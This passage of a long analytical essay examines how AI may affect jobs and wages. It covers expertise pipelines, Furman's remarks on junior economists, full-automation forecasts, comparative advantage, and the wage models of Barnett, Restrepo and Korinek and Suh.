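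The delayed effect comes when the juniors firms didn't hire would have become experts. Suppose that firms permanently cut junior hiring by 20%, that becoming an expert takes ten years, and that 3.3% of experts leave each year, as a career of about thirty years would imply.

| Years after the cut | Junior hiring | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 94 |
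| 30 | 80 | 90 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 |

The shortage takes decades to develop, and firms could not end it quickly by hiring more juniors, who would need ten years to learn. Gan acknowledges that nobody has tested this prediction. Nobody could have yet, because the people firms didn't hire in 2023 would still be juniors today. The table also leaves out a loss of quality among the juniors who do get hired, who may become worse judges of basic work if they do less of it themselves.

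Whether the shortage would matter depends on how soon AI can judge the work. If AI can check an audit better than an experienced auditor within ten years, firms will have saved money by not training auditors they no longer needed. If it takes thirty years, they will be short of experienced auditors for most of that time. Firms have to decide now whether to train people, without knowing how long AI will take, and each can hope to hire experts that other firms have trained.

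### Furman and the junior economists

In October 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama, told Axios that he would now "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose AI systems over 20 staff who had PhDs or were working towards them. Many former colleagues objected, and Furman defended and extended the claim in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026).

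About 35 people worked at the CEA when Furman ran it, and he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of their work. As a junior staff member there in the 1990s, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it.

Furman thinks AI could not do the job of chair of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), because the job consists mostly of meetings, briefings for the president and testimony to Congress. How well a job is protected depends on the kind of work it involves, and seniority matters only because senior people tend to do more of the protected kind. He expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, to be safer than some senior economists at the CEA, who mostly write analysis at a computer.

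Furman knows both jobs well, but his percentages are guesses, and he admits that his essay contains almost no data. Epoch AI found that recent models fall short of its standard for employees, so 95% seems high for work that nobody corrects. Furman assumes that an expert like Stiglitz would direct the AI and could catch its mistakes. The CEA could not count on having such an expert if nobody were training new ones.

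*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects replies to the original remark. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, wrote that a White House wants to know how a report fits the president's agenda as well as what it means for the economy, and that AI is bad at reading a room. He may be right, but that weakness protects the people who attend the meetings more than the juniors who prepare their papers.

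Casey Mulligan, the chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, said that after he built AI tools at two federal offices, research became better and quicker, and the offices needed more economists because people asked for more research. In the terms used for call centres, demand was elastic. Two offices are a small sample, and Mulligan did not say whether the extra economists were junior or senior.

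Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, objected that Furman's junior staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury, set up a research centre at Yale and serve in later administrations. "No model does that," she wrote. Her objection seems the hardest to answer. Anna Wong of Bloomberg liked that AI lets a senior person pursue an idea without depending on anyone, but feared that if no young experts replaced the old ones, the ideas would eventually come from AI too.

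Furman's own career supports Sahm. He writes that he would not be the person he is today without the junior job that he thinks AI could now do. Most of the CEA's staff stay only for a while, so universities, the Treasury and later presidents get much of the benefit of their training. A chair who replaced them with AI would gain the savings, while institutions that had no say in the decision would lose that benefit. The posts might survive if the government paid for them as training, as Medicare already does for many junior doctors in American hospitals.

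## Horses, comparative advantage and the claim that all jobs will go

Furman thinks AI could do nearly all of his first job but not his last. Some people go further and expect machines to do every kind of work better or more cheaply than people, leaving employers no reason to hire anyone.

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, is the best known of those who expect AI to replace all jobs. Chicago Booth Review quotes him as saying that if AI turns out well, "probably none of us will have a job". Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing your own vegetables when you could buy them at a shop.

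In a September 2026 interview, Musk said that robots could take over childcare, teaching and care of the elderly, and that people would receive a "universal high income". Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, points out that he has made similar predictions for years and keeps pushing back the date. Musk also advised young people to get a broad education so they would know what to ask the robots for. Three days after the interview came out, he told reporters at the White House that robots would give everyone better medical care. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, a reporter called back that this would not help people without a job, and Musk replied, "Jobs have always changed," which is a much weaker claim than that jobs will disappear.

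The company Mechanize states the strong claim more consistently. In *Life after work*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), call the automation of all human labour inevitable and say they want to bring it about "as soon as possible". They expect wages to collapse but most people to be much better off anyway.

Other well-known forecasts predict much less. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* reports that the big AI companies aim to build systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", not all of it. In 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and he has also spoken of unemployment reaching 10% to 20%. Even at 20%, four out of five people who wanted a job would have one. Projections from his company, Anthropic, are milder. In the most extreme case in its *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*,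 American output is 32% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower, but people move into other occupations, where pay grows faster than it would without AI.

If Amodei's forecast came true, it would be a disaster for many graduates, but it would not show that all jobs will go. That claim could mean either that nobody would find paid work at any wage, or that work would no longer pay enough to live on.

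### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, compared workers to horses. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and he expected people to become less important in production in the same way.

For most of the nineteenth century, machines made horses more useful. Railways carried goods to the station and horses hauled them from there, and horses pulled the new mechanical reapers. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about fivefold between 1840 and 1900, so a horse owner in 1900 had sixty years of evidence that machines and horses were complements. But the number peaked at about 26 million around 1915 and had fallen by nearly 90%, to about 3 million, by 1960.

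Horses could still pull a plough in 1960, but their work no longer paid for their keep. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep and its ploughing is worth $150. If a tractor can then do the same ploughing for $60, nobody will pay more than $60 for the horse's work, and its owner will not replace it when it dies.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post republished with clarifications in 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith writes that horses became too expensive mainly because of the urban land their stables took up and the human time they needed. On farms, fodder mattered too, since growing it took up about a quarter of American cropland before tractors arrived.

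The usual reply to Leontief is that people, unlike horses, own property, vote and buy things. Barnett and colleagues rely on property and voting. Most families in rich countries own a house or a pension fund, and they argue that even small holdings would provide a comfortable income if full automation made the economy many times larger. Governments could support everyone else. Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. They calculate that a tenfold rise in American output and tax revenue could pay for retirement at 18 on more than $150,000 a year.

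Barnett and colleagues compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. But the migrants cannot claim most of these benefits, so how well people live depends heavily on who is entitled to a share. Barnett and colleagues admit that people with no property could be in trouble, though they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. The risk looks much larger for someone with no savings in a poor country that owns few of the machines.

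The growth of social spending over the past century also offers limited reassurance, because it happened in economies that needed their workers, who could strike and whose wages governments could tax. Voters might keep their influence without that bargaining power, but this history doesn't show whether they would.

The argument that jobs will survive because firms need customers is weaker. A firm that replaces its staff saves all their wages and loses only the few sales it made to them. If every firm does the same, the owners of the machines can spend the money that workers used to spend, though they may buy different things.

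These differences from horses protect people's incomes rather than their jobs. Someone who lives on dividends or a state pension is much better off than an unwanted horse, but no employer has to hire them.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have a better argument that jobs would survive, based on comparative advantage, and it works even if AI is better at everything. Producers have a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. Suppose that people and AI can both write reports and give lessons.

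| | Reports in an hour | Lessons in an hour | Cost of one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 reports |
| Person | 1 | 2 | half a report |

The AI is 100 times as fast as a person at writing reports and 25 times as fast at giving lessons. But in the time each needs to give one lesson, the AI could write two reports and a person could write only half of one. People should therefore teach, and the AI should write reports.

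Suppose there are 10 hours of AI time and 50 hours of human time, and customers want 100 lessons. If the AI gives the lessons, it spends 2 hours teaching and writes 800 reports in the other 8. The people write 50 reports in their 50 hours, for a total of 850. If the people give all 100 lessons instead, the AI can spend its 10 hours writing 1,000 reports. That is 150 more reports from the same hours, which is a reason to employ the teachers.

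How much could they earn? A person gives two lessons an hour, which would take the AI 2/50, or 0.04, of an hour. Nobody will pay the person more than 0.04 of the cost of an AI-hour. In general,

highest possible wage = cost of an AI-hour × (person's output / AI's output),

using the task where the person compares best with the AI. If an AI-hour rents for $100, the teacher can earn at most $4 an hour. If it rents for $10, the most the teacher can earn is 40 cents. To earn $20, the teacher would need AI-hours to cost at least $500. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives a similar limit for a whole economy.

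Comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a living wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

The wage of 40 cents an hour is not quite as bad as it sounds, because reports and lessons would be cheap too. With AI-hours at $10, a report costs 10 cents and a lesson 20 cents, so an hour's pay buys four reports or two lessons. It buys the same when AI-hours cost $100. Without AI, the person could have produced one report or two lessons in an hour. Low wages therefore hurt mainly when people need things that AI has not made cheaper. Food, housing and energy are the most worrying examples because they depend on natural resources that AI may also need.

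### Will computing power stay scarce?

Smith thinks wages could stay high because AI runs on computing power and people do not. Computing power will always be limited, so its owners will have to choose how to use it. In his example, a certain amount of it can produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor can produce only $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor.

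This works as long as there is enough $2,000 engineering to keep the AI busy. Suppose computing power becomes more plentiful and its price falls to $900. A patient who uses the AI then gets $1,000 of value for $900, a gain of $100. The human doctor offers only $200 of value, so must charge $100 or less to compete. If the AI's price fell to $800, the doctor would have to work for nothing. Below that, the patient would choose the AI even if the doctor were free, and the doctor would need to find other work.

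Smith argues that computing power will not become cheap in this sense, however much of it there is, because a richer society will want more from AI and the value of its best uses will keep rising. But the value of the last unit of computing power, not the total value of AI, limits the doctor's pay. If computing power grows a hundredfold and the total value it produces grows tenfold, the average value of each unit falls to a tenth of what it was.

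He also mentions Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that computing power will stay hard to make. This is misleading because factories' output has grown much faster than their cost, and the price of a given amount of computing has fallen enormously.

Smith never claimed that high wages were certain, and he stresses this in the 2026 version. He worries that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people cannot afford fuel or food. He describes a milder case along the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and sometimes leave households short. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

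Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, made the pessimistic case earlier in 2025, in a piece for Epoch AI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work. Adding such AI is like adding workers. If L is the number of workers, human and artificial, K is the amount of other capital, W is land and A is the level of technology, then

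output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

Barnett thinks AI workers could multiply much faster than factories and roads. With the illustrative values a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, if the number of workers grows a thousandfold but capital grows only tenfold, the wage falls to about an eighth of its old level unless technology improves. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls only by half, because land is the only thing in short supply. Technology would then only have to double to make up for the fall.

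Barnett agrees that technology might improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years. But he argues that it cannot do so forever, because physics limits how good technology can get. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, land and energy will limit output, and adding more AI workers will reduce wages.

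In a world without AI, wages could not stay below what people need to survive, because the population would shrink and the shortage of workers would push wages back up. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so with them wages could stay below that level. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred.

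The argument from physics is convincing about the very distant future, but it does little to support a forecast for the next 20 years. That forecast depends on whether AI workers multiply much faster than everything they need to work with. It also requires AI that can do all physical work, which would take a very large number of robots.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that people would have a comparative advantage in something and that wages could collapse if AI competed with people for land and energy. They differ mainly on what will run short first. If chips run short, AI will be expensive to use and people can charge more for their work. If chips are plentiful but energy or land is scarce, people will earn less and pay more for what they need.

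### Services that people want from a person

Both arguments assume that customers care only about the result, but for some services they also care who provides it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, calls this part of the economy the relational sector and suggests that its services may stay scarce when other things are abundant.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast with his fellow economist Andrey Fradkin, Seth Benzell gives an extreme example of income that a machine cannot earn, however clever it is. Under Jewish law, the parents of certain firstborn sons pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin disagrees, saying he can easily imagine a virtual kohen, and Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

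There is little evidence from ordinary markets about demand for human work that machines can also do. Chess is the clearest case, since people still watch human players even though a free program plays better. But top events have room for few players, and correspondence chess offers little money. Horses are a similar case, as Americans now keep several million, mostly for riding and sport. In experiments published in 2021, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people preferred human to robotic labour more strongly when a product had symbolic value. The results don't show whether customers would keep paying for human labour if the machine's version cost a hundredth as much.

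The evidence from teaching is mixed. AI tutors matched human ones in *StudentBench*, which suggests students do not need a person to explain the material. But most students in the Tennessee trial hardly wrote to their AI tutor. If children work harder for a teacher they know, schools will have a reason to keep teachers even when AI explains the material just as well.

The preference for services from a person would not have to be very strong to support wages if the economy grew enough. Suppose workers now receive 60% of an output of 100, or 60 in total. AI then raises output to 1,000, the tenfold increase that Barnett and colleagues call very conservative, and takes over everything except the services that people want from a person. If people spend 10% of all income on those services and all of that money goes to workers, total wages are 100. The labour share falls from 60% to 10%, but the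 average worker earns two thirds more.

If people spent only 5% of their income this way, total wages would be 50, and the average worker would earn about a sixth less. With tenfold growth, they would have to spend 6% for wages to stay the same. Benzell guesses that the labour share will be between 5% and 20% a century after the arrival of AI that can do all work, so wages could fall or rise within his range. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that they will be higher than today. Fradkin puts the chance at 80%, but also thinks demand for such services has limits, since people need only so many live music performances.

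Even if this sector employed everyone, it might not reward skill. A customer who just wants a human waiter can choose from almost the whole population. As with the school crossing guards, people don't earn a high wage for expertise that everybody has. Chess players and musicians are different because audiences want to see someone who is unusually good. Human capital would keep its value where people admire human excellence for its own sake, but relatively few people make a living that way.

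### Forecasts that failed

People have long predicted the end of work. According to Chicago Booth Review, Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment", although he expected it to be temporary.

The most quoted forecast is from 1965, when Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". His earlier forecast about chess was also too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, records that in 1958 he and Allen Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

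Simon was wrong about how soon machines would gain certain abilities, but he did not predict that jobs would disappear. In a 1966 letter to the New York Review of Books, he dismissed automation as a bogeyman and expected scarcity to remain the real economic problem. His mistake is a reason to doubt confident dates for AI's abilities. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is more relevant to jobs, because AI became good at reading many scans, yet hospitals kept hiring them.

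The Archive includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so we also can't use it to measure how often forecasters are right. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and found that most had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, did worst. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 months would have done quite well.

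AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

But most forecasters, including Todd, were about right in expecting AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now, even though over the same 18 months they underestimated what it could do. That underestimate makes it harder to dismiss the all-jobs claim by citing past failures, but the small economic effect so far is a reason not to infer from the mathematics that jobs are about to disappear.

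Employers may need time to use abilities that AI has had for only a few months, in which case the effects would appear once employers catch up. Another possible explanation is that AI still lacks abilities that most jobs require, such as judging open-ended work. The effects would then not appear until somebody builds a better AI.

### How quickly organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept both explanations. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how soon it does so will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them argued in 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy, and is not a separate species of intelligence.

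Their main example is medicine. AI may soon discover promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cut the first stage to a month, patients would still wait about eight years instead of twelve. There would also be many more drugs to test, so the people who run trials would be in greater demand.

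Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such obstacles as permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Their argument is therefore a poor defence of any particular job, because successful reform would remove some of the delays that keep people employed.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. That agrees with Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees.

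Electricity spread slowly through American factories because owners had to put up new buildings. AI may spread faster, since an office can start using a better model the day it comes out. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. In the start-up experiment, companies that saw how others had organised around AI earned more and did not want more workers.

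Slow adoption delays job losses without preventing them, but the delay matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to study. Someone who starts work at 22 and retires at 65 has a working life of 43 years. If organisations took 30 years to automate an occupation, it could still support most of a career for someone who joined it now, though their children would have little reason to enter it.

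## A model of wages when machines can do all work

Slow adoption would postpone the day when machines could do every job. Restrepo built a model of what people could earn after that. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which he defines as knowing how to do every economically valuable kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. He then works out what happens to wages as computing power keeps growing.

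### People, computing power and output

The model has many kinds of work, and both people and computers can contribute to each of them:

work done = L + Q/α.

Here L is the hours people spend on that kind of work, Q is the computing power used for it, and α is the computing power needed to match one hour of a person's time. Before AGI, α is infinite for work that no computer can do. AGI makes α finite for all work, including physical work, where Q also includes the energy that machines use.

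A finite α means that computers could replace people, though doing so may cost too much. Restrepo treats the human touch the same way. An AI therapist might need a huge amount of computing power to make up for not being human, but he assumes that some amount would be enough.

Output, Y, depends on how much of each kind of work gets done:

Y = F(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ),

where each X is the amount of one kind of work. The function F can take many forms, as long as doubling all the work doubles output and adding more of only one kind brings smaller and smaller gains. Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit, and that competition pays workers and owners of computing power what they add to output.

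### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if endless growth in output requires the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, to grow without limit too. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing forever while both stay limited. Restrepo's examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He thinks hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

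When Benzell and Fradkin discussed the paper, Fradkin complained that "bottleneck" is a confusing word. People usually use it for a step that AI cannot do yet, but Restrepo uses it for the work that AI is certain to take over.

Suppose that computers did everything except one kind of bottleneck work. As computing power grew, the rest of the economy would expand, but the number of people available for that work would not, so an extra hour of it would become more valuable. Eventually, computing power would be worth more doing that work than doing anything else, and firms would automate it. The value of supplementary work need not rise like this, so people may keep some of it.

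This is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require both sides to specialise. In the earlier example, which had only ten hours of AI time, people gave all the lessons and AI wrote the reports. With far more AI time, customers would want more lessons than people could give, so AI would teach as well.

### Steady wages and a vanishing labour share

A small economy with invented numbers shows how this works. It has 20 analysts and 80 electricians, who cannot do each other's jobs, and

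Y = 2√(X₁ × X₂),

where X₁ is the amount of analysis and X₂ the amount of electrical work. Both are bottlenecks. Without AI, output is 2√(20 × 80) = 80. Analysts are scarce, so one more would add 2 to output and each earns 2. An electrician earns 0.5.

Now suppose that AGI arrives, and that matching an analyst takes one unit of computing power while matching an electrician takes four.

| Computing power | Output | Analyst's wage | Electrician's wage | Average wage | Labour share |
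|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 60 | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 300 | 320 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 53% |
| 3,000 | 1,670 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 15,170 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1% |

At first, firms use computers only for analysis. Analysts' pay falls, while electricians' pay rises because each of them has more analysis to work with. Once computing power passes 300 units, firms use some of it for electrical work too, and wages stop changing.

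They stop because an electrician now saves the economy exactly four units of computing power, and an analyst saves one. Counted this way, the workers are equivalent to 20 × 1 + 80 × 4 = 340 units. Each unit, whether human or machine, adds 0.5 to output, so

Y = 0.5 × (Q + 340).

People and computers used to multiply each other's output, but now their contributions simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, the same thing eventually happens whatever the form of F:

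output = A × (Q + C)

wage = A × α

labour share = C / (Q + C).

A is the output from one more unit of computing power, and C is the computing power needed to match all the workers together. Each worker's wage uses the α for the work they can do that is hardest for computers to match. C stays the same while Q grows, so the labour share approaches zero even though nobody's wage falls.

The same limit applies to supplementary work. If matching an hour of a musician's work took ten units of computing power, each worth 0.5, nobody would pay a musician more than 5 an hour. If audiences valued an hour of music at 3, musicians would keep the work and earn 3. In the model, people keep such work because it pays too little to be worth automating. Restrepo suggests that people might keep much of today's work for this reason. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*,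 presented this possibility as a prediction.

In the example, if half of each group stopped working, output would fall by half before AI and by about 0.6% with 30,000 units of computing power. Restrepo writes that in such a world "we would not be missed", which gives the paper its title.

Wages level off partly because this version of the model leaves out scientific progress. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the research. The growth rate of technology there eventually equals the growth rate of computing power divided by β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The equations imply that wages grow at the same rate as technology. If computing power grew by 20% a year and β were 2, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 30%. Workers could buy more every year, although the labour share would still fall towards zero.

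### What happens to scarce skills

The analysts in the example lose three quarters of their pay, although they are as good at their work as before and there are no more of them. Their wage was high because analysts were scarce. After AGI, their pay depends on how much computing power it takes to match them, and no longer on how many analysts there are.

Electricians gain in this example because their work is assumed to be harder for computers to match. This assumption follows Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics or logic. If electrical work also took only one unit of computing power, both groups would earn 1. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for both kinds of work, each unit would produce twice as much and wages would stay the same. A skill therefore pays well if it is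 harder for computers to match than other skills.

Training could still raise a worker's wage. An analyst who retrained as an electrician would earn four times as much. This premium would not shrink as more people retrained, because computers would do a little less electrical work and the price of computing power would still set the wage. In Goldin and Katz's race between education and technology, by contrast, such a premium shrinks as more people acquire the skill. A better algorithm for electrical work could remove the electrician's premium at once, even if there were few electricians.

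Human capital therefore keeps some value in the model, but it no longer earns extra pay for being rare. For people who spent years acquiring a rare skill because it was well paid, that extra pay could be most of what they earned from it.

### Why average pay could rise

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If a tenth of the workers in the example, two analysts and eight electricians, moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce 2√(2 × 8) = 8, a tenth of the old output. If firms in the AI economy paid these ten people less than 8 in total, someone could profit by hiring them to produce in the old way. Competition therefore keeps their total pay at 8 or more, and in the example they earn 17.

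Average pay is lowest when matching an analyst's work takes four times as much computing power as matching an electrician's. Wages then end up exactly where they were before AI. In the model, total wages therefore never fall below their pre-AI level, though the wages of a particular group could.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy without AI, but the present economy is already partly automated.

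In the example, whether AI raises or lowers the average wage depends on the starting point of the comparison. Suppose there are 3,000 units of computing power, but AI can do only analysis. An electrician earns 6.1, an analyst earns 0.16, and the average wage is 4.95. If someone then finds an algorithm for electrical work, output rises from 983 to 1,670, but an electrician's pay falls to 2 and the average wage to 1.70. That average is still more than double the average before AI, but electricians would have just lost two thirds of their pay.

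Restrepo's account of the transition allows for such losses. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, firms adopt AI gradually and total wages rise throughout. If missing algorithms hold it back, wages can jump up or down, and pay for a skill falls suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that depended on it. Until then, people with that skill may earn a large premium. Lichtenberg compares this to the pay of construction workers on data centre projects, who earn about 32% more than those on other sites. A building boom could explain their higher pay just as well.

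Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that people will earn what they add to output. If AI's owners became rich enough to dominate politics, the rules that determine pay might change in their favour.

### How long people would still matter

The labour share vanishes only if computing power keeps growing. If it stopped at 300 units in the example, workers would keep receiving 53% of income.

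Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. To match the brains of eight billion people, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold. AI might need much less computing power than a brain to do the same work, so these figures are a poor guide to when the economy might reach the model's limit, but they show how far away it could be.

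Thompson and colleagues think the growth may slow. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms could make up for much of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold improvement.

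Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The transition could therefore matter more to people alive today than the final outcome.

Physical work might be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows that if computers can never do some essential physical work, labour's share of income can settle above zero. In the paper's example, if AI could never do electrical work, electricians would receive about half of all income and their wages would rise without limit.

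If physical work is very hard but not impossible to automate, people have more time before machines can do all work. In Bara's numerical illustration, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, assuming that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year, AI would take over physical work after only about 27 years.

### Work that people want from people

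Thompson and colleagues think computing power may be unable to replace athletes, for much the same reason that people still watch human chess players. This alone would not preserve the labour share. They point out that output can keep growing without people if AI can do enough kinds of work, even if it can't do all of them.

Their objection about spending is more serious for Restrepo's conclusion. As people get richer, they tend to spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. The assumption that doubling all work doubles output leaves this out, because F covers what consumers want as well as how firms produce it. If people kept spending a fixed share of their income on services that only people could provide, as in the earlier calculation, the labour share would not vanish.

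In his slides about the model, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo replies that human art and sport would have to compete with entertainment made by AI. He adds that even if everyone thought some art form was infinitely valuable, only a few people would earn growing wages from it. This argument is convincing for performers, because millions of people can watch the same one, but less so for carers and teachers, who can look after only a few people at a time.

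### Land and energy

The argument about a zone without AI assumes that people can set one up without taking anything the AI economy wants, but they would need land and energy. Suppose the ten workers could still produce 8, but an AI company would pay 5 to use their land for a data centre. Anyone who hired them to work in the old way would have to match that rent, leaving 3 for wages. The guarantee on average pay would then fail, for the same reason that wages fell in the earlier example with fixed land.

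Restrepo accepts this but thinks the losses would be limited, because AGI would also help expand supplies of land and energy. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is reassuring for people who own land, but a tenant could end up with lower pay and a higher rent.

Benzell raises the same objection, that AI might use up what a breakaway economy needed. He also worries that if building more AI paid better, nobody would invest in tools for people, so wages could fall even if land were plentiful.

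### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages year by year on the way to full automation. They measure a task's complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do it, and assume machines take over the simplest tasks first. Machines eventually do every task if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

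A limit on what people can do unaided seems more plausible, since a brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. New occupations do not remove this limit. Korinek and Suh point out that the new job of writing prompts for AI combines mental operations that people have always used, such as reading and evaluating.

In this model, automation first raises wages because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages later fall as displaced workers compete for too few tasks. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages grow until machines do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%, even though some tasks still need people. The fall comes later if the economy has more capital, so wages depend on how fast investment adds capital compared with how fast automation spreads.

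| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with no end | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

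When the complexity of tasks has no limit, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds compared with how fast capital can grow. With the constants in these simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, wages collapse. At lower rates of automation wages keep growing, and faster automation speeds up their growth when the rate is below 9% but slows it between 9% and 18%.

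A collapse in wages is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee. With Korinek and Suh's constants, the wage starts at about 1.40 and falls by 64%, to 0.50, under full automation. A worker in their model would also earn 0.50 with no machines. So wages never fall below their level in an economy without machines, but people whose present wages depend on machines can still lose much of their pay.

Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills. Once machines can do the most complex tasks a worker is capable of, that worker's human capital loses its special value. Among these workers, those with the most human capital lose the most. A shrinking group with rarer abilities may earn more and more until machines can do their most complex tasks too.

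Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When 10% of income goes to land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always need people. Faster technological progress, however, could make wages rise again after a collapse.

A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, limiting automation from about year 14 would keep wages growing, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it would have been without the limits.

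### Newer models that leave work for people

Several papers from 2026 reach more hopeful results. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. More automation should therefore raise wages, even as the labour share falls. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Their findings agree with the early part of Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation raises wages before it lowers them, and do not rule out the later fall.

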